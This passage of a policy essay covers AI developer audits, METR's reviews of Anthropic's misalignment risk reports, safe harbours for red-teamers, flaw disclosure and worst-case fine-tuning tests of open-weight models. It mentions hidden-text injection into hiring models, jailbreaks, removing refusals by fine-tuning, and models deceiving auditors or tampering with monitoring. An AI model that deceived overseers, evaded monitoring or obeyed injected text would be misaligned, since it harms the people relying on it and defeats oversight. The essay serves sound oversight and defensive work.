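Several proposals would give hosts a larger role, including the platform checks in the framework that Z.ai co-wrote and the usage figures that the California report suggests. Schnurr wants the AI industry to set up a shared incident database, as aviation and cybersecurity have done, and wants cloud companies to give providers of high-risk systems access to relevant logs.

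Giving a download site the duties of a high-risk provider would make little sense. The site's operators do not know that the firm is building a hiring tool, and they could not test every upload for every possible use. Requiring them to remove models with serious flaws would stop some new downloads but would not fix the supermarket's copy. The requirement might also lead them to delete harmless models to be safe.

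A duty to pass on warnings would be cheaper and more useful. The site could show a developer's warning on the page of every version it knows to be derived from the flawed model, and email users who had asked for notices. The warning would not reach everyone, because some people download without an account or get their copy elsewhere, and some uploaders don't say which model they started from. The software firm could sign up for notices when it downloads the model, and would then at least know to test its tool again.

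## Third-party audits of closed-model developers

Software firms that build on a closed model, regulators and the public have to rely on the developer's own claims for much of what they want to know. An auditor can examine the confidential material on their behalf and report the findings, as accountants do with company accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for auditing AI developers this way. Several of its co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from a bigger market for audits.

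### How an audit works

Suppose a developer says that its filters block requests for help with biological weapons. The auditor first has to turn this into a testable claim, for instance that the filters run on every product and stop at least 99% of such requests. The auditor can also compare the company's practices with its published policies, the law or industry best practice.

If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to work on standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient one. They also want a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it audits, and trials of other ways to pay auditors.

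Once the two sides have agreed on access, the auditor tests the filters. If the auditor sends 300 requests chosen at random from a large and varied set and none gets through, it can be about 95% confident that the failure rate for that set is below 1%. (As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of tests, so showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000.) But real attackers reword a request until something works, so the auditor also needs red-teamers who do the same.

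Even thorough tests of the public product can miss a serious failure. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. The Next Web reported this under the title *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An auditor who tested only the public service could have found every filter working. Finding the gap would have required a list of all the company's systems, logs showing where the filters ran, or a frank conversation with an engineer. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of examining the most visible system and treating it as typical of the rest.

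The auditor then writes an opinion covering what it examined, how confident it is and what it could not check. The company can correct factual errors but should not influence the conclusions. Its board, and perhaps a regulator, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

The consequences of an unfavorable audit opinion depend mostly on who required the audit. A company that volunteered for one can fix the problem before publication or ignore it, and some contracts let the company stop the auditor from publishing. A regulator with legal powers could order repairs or impose a fine. Repairs are feasible for a closed model because the developer can add a missing filter for every user at once.

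### Levels of access

The usual way of classifying auditors' access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Besides black-box and white-box access, the paper describes "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the company trained, tested and deployed the model. The table also includes interviews with staff.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can establish | What it leaves open |
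|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send requests and read the answers | That the model can do something dangerous, or that a safeguard fails | Whether better prompts or fine-tuning would bring out more |
| Partial internals | See, for example, the probabilities behind each word or some of the model's internal signals | Some weaknesses and hidden abilities that the answers alone do not show | How the model behaves after changes the auditor cannot make |
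| Full weights | Fine-tune the model, attack it more efficiently and study its internal workings | A better estimate of the worst it could do | What the training data contained, and what other models the company has |
| Company documents, data and staff | Read test records, logs and incident reports, and interview people | Whether the company followed its own rules and reported its tests fairly | What the model would do in situations nobody tested, and anything the company hid |

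Querying a model can prove that a danger exists much more easily than it can rule one out. One working cyberattack shows that the model can write one, but a hundred failures may only mean that the auditor wrote poor prompts. Access to the full weights reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. It would not have helped with the contractors' chats, because the fault was in how Anthropic ran its systems. Documents alone are not enough either, because the auditor would be relying on tests that the company designed and ran itself.

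Developers worry that auditors will leak their weights or trade secrets. Casper, Ezell and colleagues suggest an interface that lets auditors run their own programs on the weights but not copy the weights. Brundage and colleagues also suggest monitored laptops and work on company premises. They mention a trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AISI used secure computer chips to keep both the model and the tests private. So far the trial has covered only small systems not in commercial use.

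### Assurance levels

Two audits can both end with "we found no serious problems" after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much an opinion is worth:

| Level | Time | Access and methods | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on and off; some internal documents; a few interviews | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
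| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial internals, logs and safety documents; repeats of some company tests; interviews across departments | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full weights of every model, training data, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
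| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, checks on the chips, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the costs are loose estimates. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be possible by the middle of the year, and the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest, if companies and funders invested heavily. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and would most likely be used to verify an agreement between countries that distrust each other, such as the United States and China.

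They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Both categories apply whether or not a developer publishes its weights. They define a frontier model as one no more than a year behind the best, so the leading open-weight models qualify. They suggest that "most advanced" could mean companies whose systems came within three months of the best at some point in the past year. On AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by four to seven months, so its developer, Z.ai, would need only AAL-1 by that measure. Moonshot might need AAL-2, because its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above GPT-6 Astra on a general index. A regulator would have to specify which tests count.

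### Audit duties in Europe and the United States

No law yet requires anything like AAL-3. The table compares the EU's Code of Practice with an Illinois bill and a federal proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat). Their June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, later became the FRONTIER Act. The details here come from the Future of Privacy Forum's description of the June draft.

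| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of systemic-risk models that have signed the Code | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Thresholds | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 training operations | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Largely the same as in Illinois |
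| Duty | Have qualified outsiders evaluate the model | Undergo an independent audit | Have a licensed organisation check compliance and judge whether the safeguards are adequate |
| How often | For each model, with exceptions | Yearly | Within a year of enactment, then every six months |
| Highest penalty | For breaching the AI Act: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately |
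| Status | In use; the Commission has had powers to enforce the Act since August 2026 | Through the legislature, and awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026 | Not law |

The EU duty is narrower than an audit because the outsiders evaluate a model, not the company. A provider can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the provider looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a 20-working-day public call, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives providers little reason to help train more of them. An open-weight developer would probably struggle to use the first exception by comparing its model to a closed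 one with the same abilities, because users cannot remove the closed model's safeguards.

The AI Act still requires providers that have not signed the Code, including Moonshot, Z.ai and Meta, to evaluate their systemic-risk models, but it lets them do the testing themselves.

The American draft goes further. Developers would have to show the verification organisation unredacted documents, though they could limit access to protect trade secrets. The organisation would have to report its methods, any limits on its work and any serious weakness it found. The head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, could order extra audits after a serious incident or a major change to a model. The government would also license auditors, which the Illinois bill does not provide for.

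A developer that delivered its audit 30 days late could owe up to $30 million under the draft. That would be many times the likely cost of the audit, whereas a large company could choose to pay a single fine of about $1 million instead of being audited. If Congress passed the draft, its three-year ban on state laws about model development could also override the Illinois audit requirement. Any version still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 would have to be reintroduced. Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls it a variation on the FRONTIER Act.

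Both American measures depend on computation and revenue, so publishing a model's weights doesn't affect whether its developer must be audited. But the computation threshold excludes most open-weight developers, as it does in California. A company that releases both open-weight and closed models is more likely to be covered. OpenAI, for example, would be covered by either measure because of its closed models, and an auditor could then look at how it decided to publish gpt-oss-120b.

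### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has assessed Anthropic several times in 2026 under different terms. These voluntary assessments give some idea of what outsiders can learn from each kind of access.

The review published in October concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about this danger into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and another is that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment the company already knows about. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was low, whereas in February it had called the risk very low.

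Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

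The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their overall verdict stayed the same, so a careful reader of the public report could have reached it too, but would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. If the risk is low only because the models are limited, weak monitoring will become more dangerous as they improve.

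Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but did not alter its conclusions. The reviewers' main limitation was that they could not check the facts in Anthropic's argument, only judge the argument itself, because they had no further access to the company. A review of this kind would not reach even AAL-1 on the scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

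Reading a document closely can still reveal a good deal. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Part of the evidence was a staff survey in which, METR found, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also found the survey too small and too crudely worded to show much. It would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

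In the autumn METR had far better access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if they were improving 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

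Here the withheld text made more difference. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate of just under two and admitted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. Readers of the public report had more reason to think that the speedup was safely below two.

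However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public could not see it. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that the redactions existed, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

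The November team saw much more than the one document the October reviewers saw, but it could publish less of what it saw, whereas the October reviewers published everything they wanted to. Deeper access gives auditors a better-informed opinion, but the public then has to rely more on their judgement. That is a good reason to give a regulator the unredacted version, as some proposals would.

### What an audit adds when the weights are public

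Anyone with the skill and hardware can already do most of the technical work in an audit of an open-weight model without asking the developer. But they cannot inspect the training data, the test records, the security of the developer's computers or any stronger models it has not released. They also cannot find out whether the developer tested the model after hostile fine-tuning and published it anyway. An audit of an open-weight developer should therefore concentrate on the last row of the access table.

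An audit of an open-weight developer has to happen earlier than an audit of a closed-model developer, before the model is released. If Moonshot's auditor found a month after release that the company had skipped its biological tests, Moonshot could run them late but could not recall the model. An audit of a closed model is still useful after release because the developer can act on the findings.

Open models are easier to audit in one respect, because downloaded weights don't change by themselves. A closed developer can change its model, filters or settings the day after an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want continuous monitoring and would have audit findings lapse when the facts behind them change. They also suggest that auditors use statistical "signatures" to confirm that customers are getting the model they tested. With an open model, a user can check a copy by comparing its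 digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. The auditor's findings about those exact weights stay true for as long as people use them. They do not cover versions that other people have fine-tuned, and new attacks can still make an old test result look too optimistic.

This suggests that closed developers need regular audits, because what they offer keeps changing, while open-weight developers need a thorough audit before each major release and lighter checks in between. The lighter checks would mainly cover the security of unreleased weights and whether the developer answers reports of flaws. Neither the Illinois bill nor the federal draft makes this distinction. A six-monthly audit could come four months after an open-weight release, too late to affect the decision to publish.

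For both open and closed developers, the EU and American thresholds rely on companies' own figures for training computation. An auditor with access to records of a company's chips could also check those figures, although Brundage and colleagues warn that this is technically difficult and that auditors at the lower levels would have to take much of the information on trust.

### Capture, weak standards and cost

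Auditors can become too close to the companies they examine. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

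METR takes no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on the company for access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped its process and some of its judgement calls. The terms have sometimes favoured the developer. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and had ten working days of access for its own tests, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed it off.

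METR's record suggests that it judges Anthropic independently, however. It has exposed a counting error by the company, said that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold, and given a blunt verdict on its evidence. But METR's three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports all agreed that the risk was low or very low. An honest evaluator or a timid one could have reached that result, and outsiders can't tell which METR is without seeing the evidence. The terms of METR's work have at least improved. In October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and it has no veto over the risk analyses they publish, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. A law could make such access permanent, and the federal draft's licences would make auditors answerable to someone other than the developer. Brundage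 and colleagues also want a body that audits the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

The lack of agreed standards is a harder problem, because even an independent auditor needs something to measure against. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on alignment tests only because it was trained to. Cotra, who works with METR but writes in a personal capacity, would prefer outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge both the company and the investigators.

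This objection is strong against the part of the federal draft that asks auditors whether a company's safeguards against catastrophe are adequate. An auditor who signs "adequate" every six months would be officially approving what is largely a guess. The objection is weaker against audits of plain facts. An auditor doesn't need a theory of misalignment to find out whether the filters ran on every system, whether the company reported all its test results and who can copy the weights. A sensible law would start with a list of such facts and, for the rest, require published investigations without a pass or fail.

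The largest developers should be able to afford audits. Two AAL-2 audits a year, at $1 million each, would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 0.4% of its revenue. A developer of open models with $10 million in revenue would spend up to 12% of its revenue on two AAL-1 audits, which is a good reason to keep a revenue threshold or have someone else pay.

Qualified auditors are probably scarcer than money. METR's autumn study took about 27 person-weeks to examine one question at one company. If every six-monthly audit covered four questions in the same depth, each developer would need four or five full-time auditors year-round. The six METR staff now at Anthropic would be just about enough to audit that company.

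## Access for outside red-teamers

Unlike auditors, who examine what a developer has agreed to show them, independent researchers are neither hired nor chosen by the developer and can look for whatever they like. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists weaknesses that such researchers found in models after release, including some safeguards that worked less well in languages with few speakers.

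### What stops researchers on closed models

Terms of service usually forbid bypassing a model's safeguards, which is what red-teamers try to do. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found such terms at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney, among others. They also knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One of these researchers, the artist and co-author Reid Southen, had shown that Midjourney's image generator copied existing work. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without explanation. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

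Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine appeals. The figures don't show how many of the banned users were researchers.

Researchers also worry about lawsuits. US law lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or bypass technical protections on copyrighted work, and a developer could argue that red-teaming does either. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. Longpre and colleagues report that such worries lead researchers to pick less sensitive topics and to share serious findings only with people they know. Their evidence comes from informal conversations among colleagues who had all chosen to do this work, so it leaves out anyone who was put off altogether.

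Cost is another obstacle. Anthropic offers safety researchers free API use, normally worth $1,000 (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*). AISI says one full run of its simulated network attack costs $85 on Opus, so $1,000 would pay for 11 runs. AISI used ten to test a single model. Anthropic sometimes gets thousands of applications in a week and does not reply to the unsuccessful ones.

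Even with an account and money, researchers may not know what they are testing. The developer can change the model between two experiments. When a request fails, the cause could be the model, a filter or the app. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that deliberately weakened answers to requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, without telling the user, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in a 319-page document, and after protests it apologised and made the safeguard visible to users. It had expected about 0.03% of traffic to be affected, but a study of how well Fable 5 does AI research would have consisted largely of such requests and would have underestimated the model's ability.

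Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can show whether a model noticed that someone was testing it. Closed developers often hide it, and OpenAI (2026) rewards people who report outputs that reveal proprietary information about its models' reasoning, so that it can stop the leak.

### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues proposed two promises that developers could make to researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its published rules for reporting flaws. It would waive any terms of service that forbid the research and vouch for the researchers if someone else sued them. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would restore any it suspended wrongly. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, stay away from other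 people's data and keep sensitive details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

How well a safe harbour protects researchers depends partly on who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for conventional security research, but reserved that decision for themselves, so a researcher who embarrassed the company could lose protection. Longpre and colleagues want protection to depend on whether the researcher followed the rules, which a court could check afterwards. Criminals would gain little from this, because they would lose protection if they broke the rules.

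The technical promise is harder to keep, since a company has to decide whether to block an account before it knows what the user intends. The hacking groups that CrowdStrike studied often got past safeguards by claiming to be authorised testers. One solution is for universities or non-profits to vet researchers, give them access through the institution's own account and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in research on Meta's social media data. But a company could choose to accept only friendly institutions. It could instead offer a fair appeal after a suspension, which needs no vetting, but the suspension would still interrupt the research.

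Neither promise protects anyone from prosecution, and generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose. Brundage and colleagues would also limit safe harbours to people who follow established good practice, so that careless testers remain liable for harm they cause.

After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though the scope remained somewhat unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer comprehensively protected outside evaluators.

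In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs reward schemes for people who report security flaws, published a standard legal safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. It includes "limited exemptions" from terms of service and covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* says it also covers research into safety and other unexpected behaviour. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but its announcement did not name any company that had adopted the new terms.

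In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly give permission to selected people or for selected kinds of flaw:

| Scheme | Who can take part | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty | Researchers who apply | Rewards for flaws such as text that hijacks a user's AI agent | Excludes jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get round a model's refusals |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Applicants OpenAI accepts | A chance to test safeguards against biological misuse | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
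| Anthropic researcher programme | Safety researchers Anthropic accepts | Free API use | No exemption from the usage policy, and no unreleased models |
| Anthropic staff collaborations | People already working closely with an employee | A possible exemption from the usage policy | Needs internal approval |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Researchers who apply | Rewards for jailbreaks | Covers only this kind of research |

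Anthropic's usage policy of November 2026 also mentions a verification programme for security research that could help attackers or defenders, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. None of these schemes is a good fit for a researcher who has no contacts at the company and wants to study how its chatbot responds to suicidal users.

There is little evidence of results. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI's older security bounty had rewarded 409 reports by March 2026, but it covers conventional security flaws. The number suggests that people report more when a company invites and pays them to, but it doesn't show whether a promise not to sue has the same effect.

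### A shared system for reporting flaws

A safe harbour protects researchers but does not ensure that their reports reach everyone who needs them. Some flaws affect many companies' models, and developers rarely pass reports on to competitors. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting channels run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

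FLARE-AI is the team's attempt at a single form for all of them. It takes its broad definition of a flaw from a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, so a biased answer counts as well as a security hole. The researcher first says whether the flaw has already hurt someone, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the form asks for at least six pieces of information and suggests recipients based on the model. The researcher chooses among them and can send the same report to several developers, security agencies and databases.

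By default the system keeps no copy of the report, partly because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. The researcher can also download the report and send it privately.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face advised on the design, and several of the organisations involved have committed to receiving reports through it. In June 2026 the system was still a demonstration. Security researchers had tried it on real flaws they had found earlier, which helped the team fix confusing questions. Nobody had yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

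### Free access under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice goes further than a safe harbour, because companies that sign it promise access as well as protection. The text is in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Once a systemic-risk model is on the market, its provider must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version on sale;
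- that version's chain of thought, if it has one;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and its chain of thought if available.

The third of these lets evaluators measure what the model can do without having to get around its refusals. They can then test the public version to see how much the safeguards help. Providers may not train their models on the tests without permission, and they may not sue or ban evaluators who follow the rules. They may delay publication by more than 30 business days only if publishing would make the danger materially worse, or in similarly exceptional cases.

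The Code does not specify how many evaluators are adequate, and providers select them by criteria that they write and publish themselves, so they might exclude a persistent critic. The Code's exception for models as safe as one already assessed also applies to this duty. Providers can satisfy it with API access alone, so evaluators may never see the weights.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have all signed, but Anthropic's page for researchers mentions nonpublic models only for a few partners who test before release. The company may be keeping its promise another way, but researchers would not learn how from that page. The European Commission has been consulting experts on how qualified and independent outside evaluators must be. It is too early to tell how many researchers have benefited.

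### How much access closed developers should give

Wider access to a closed model brings more scrutiny, but each additional person could leak it. Suppose each research group that holds a copy of the weights has a hypothetical 1% chance of leaking them in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with ten groups and 63% with 100. A leak would permanently turn the closed model into an open one, without the testing that should come before such a release.

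API access is much less dangerous because the weights stay with the developer. A researcher given a version without safeguards could still misuse it, as could anyone who got hold of their password. Vetted access is a reasonable answer, since the developer can record what each person does and cut off their access. Its weakness is favouritism. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped people get into its programmes, and Anthropic's exemption for staff collaborators makes such contacts an official route to access. Vetting by an outside body, against published criteria, would be fairer.

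**Secure rooms** suit research that needs the model's weights. Researchers work on the company's premises or on its machines, and take away only their results. The Code allows this, but it is slow, expensive, and difficult for people who live far away or can't get a visa. Requiring it for experiments that work through an API would waste time and money.

**Delayed publication** limits what researchers can reveal but not what they can examine. The delay is usually worthwhile for a closed model because the developer can fix the flaw for every user before anyone reads about it. But the delay needs a fixed end. A non-disclosure agreement like the one for OpenAI's biology bounty can keep dangerous details from attackers, but an agreement without a time limit could also keep the public from learning that a safeguard had failed.

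These measures work best together. Anyone should be able to test the public version of a closed model under a safe harbour. Vetted researchers could use a version with fewer safeguards, and the few who need the weights could work in a secure room. All of them should know in advance when they may publish. This would make the model easier to study without requiring the depth of access that auditors get.

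### When the flaw is in weights people have downloaded

Researchers don't need special access from the developer to study an open-weight model. They can read everything it writes, including its reasoning, and they can remove its refusals. They can also keep the same copy for years, and nobody can close their account. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that red-teamers favoured Meta's Llama models for these reasons, and that they also favoured OpenAI's popular closed models. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) reported that some security researchers were leaving heavily restricted American models for open ones, including Chinese ones.

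An open-weight model's licence can still restrict red-teamers. Llama 2's licence ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in an intellectual property lawsuit. Access to open weights also cannot replace access to a product like ChatGPT, which may have hundreds of millions of users and its own flaws.

The harder problem is what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. Suppose she discovers that a hidden sentence in a job application makes an open model rank that applicant first, and that 1,000 firms use the model to sort applications. She tells the developer, who publishes corrected weights six weeks later, but only 300 firms have switched by the time she is due to publish. Publishing would let dishonest applicants exploit the other 700, but if she keeps quiet, those firms may never learn of the problem and somebody else may find it. With a closed model, the developer could have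 fixed the model for all 1,000 firms before she published.

The harm done by publishing a flaw depends on the flaw. A new way around a model's refusals is of little use to criminals who run their own copy, because they can already fine-tune the refusals away. It matters more when customers use the model through a company that adds filters, or when closed models share the weakness. Publishing the hidden sentence is worse, because it lets outsiders attack firms that have done nothing wrong.

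For flaws of that kind, coordinated disclosure can still protect many of the people at risk:

1. The researcher privately tells the developer and the companies that host the model for others. A host such as Fireworks AI could filter out the hidden text for its own customers within days, without waiting for new weights.
2. The developer publishes a corrected version, or at least a way to avoid the problem.
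3. Download sites pass on a warning. It tells deployers what to do, for instance to strip hidden text from applications, but leaves out how to carry out the attack.
4. After a fixed period the researcher publishes the finding, without a working attack if many firms are still exposed.

Even a vague warning gives attackers a hint, so the second and third steps should come close together.

The weak point is getting flaw reports to the affected firms. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests disclosure centres that send out reports by subject. Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports about Llama 3.3, and the makers of a hiring tool could subscribe to those about the model it runs on. FLARE-AI does not yet track flaws from a model to its fine-tuned versions, which its designers leave for future work. They also consulted mainly North American and European organisations, and they list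 no Chinese developers, such as Moonshot or Z.ai.

The most useful duty for open-weight developers would therefore be to publish an address for flaw reports, reply within a set time and warn the sites that distribute their models. Small developers could manage this, since it takes an inbox and someone to read it. If a developer has closed down or ignores its mail, the researcher would still have to contact those sites directly.

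## Testing open weights before they are released

An open-weight developer can be cautious while it hosts a model, but it decides only once whether to publish the weights. Before deciding, it needs to know what a capable user could turn the model into, and how much more that user could do with it than they already can.

### How a worst-case test works

Developers of open-weight models have often measured risk by counting how many harmful requests a model refuses. That says little about what happens after release, because users can train the refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe a stricter test, which OpenAI ran on gpt-oss before publishing it. Together with later advice from Tse and colleagues, it suggests five steps:

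1. Choose the threats. The developer decides which harms would be severe and who might cause them. Most users cannot modify a large model themselves, but one skilled team can remove its safeguards and republish it for everyone else, so the test should assume a skilled attacker.
2. Make a private copy of the model as dangerous as possible. The developer trains the copy to stop refusing, and then to get better at the chosen kind of harm.
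3. Run the same tests on models that people can already use.
4. Compare the results with a threshold set in advance. Tse and colleagues want a lower threshold for open weights than for a hosted model, because the developer will have no other controls to fall back on.
5. Let outsiders check the work, ideally with full access to the weights and before anyone has fixed a release date.

The third step is easy to get wrong, as these invented scores on a hacking test show:

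| | As released | After hostile fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 20% | 45% |
| Best open-weight model already available | 35% | 47% |

The new model looks safer than the older one if the developer compares them as released, but ten points more dangerous if it compares its own fine-tuned copy of the new model with the older model as released. When both are fine-tuned, the new model scores 45% and the older one 47%, so on this test the release would give a determined attacker nothing new. A developer with a fixed limit of 40% for anything downloadable would still have to withhold the new model, even though one that scores slightly higher is already public.

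### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in July 2025, citing safety concerns, according to Özcan and colleagues. Wallace and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, tested a nearly final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least $1 million for computing, who could improve an existing model but not build a comparable one from scratch. They covered biology and hacking but left out a third danger on OpenAI's list, models that improve themselves, because they thought gpt-oss was far from capable of it.

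The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. One round of training rewarded compliance with harmful requests and brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. They added specialist questions and practice with a web browser for biology. They trained the model on 264 security puzzles for hacking, then tested it on harder puzzles and simulated networks.

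| Tests of the fine-tuned gpt-oss | Compared with o3, a closed OpenAI model | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four tests by OpenAI | One point ahead on one, behind on three | Level or slightly ahead on three, clearly ahead on one |
| Biology, four tests with the non-profit SecureBio | About level on average | 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek-R1 |
| Hacking | Level or behind throughout | Not compared |

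OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models but did not greatly advance them. OpenAI considered this conclusion when it decided to publish the weights.

The two comparisons err in opposite directions. The team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models it compared it with, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add to them. In the biology tests, it used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get by tricking the public version, but few attackers could get that much out of a hosted model. The o3 comparison is therefore better evidence that gpt-oss fell below OpenAI's danger level than that its release added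 little to what attackers could already do.

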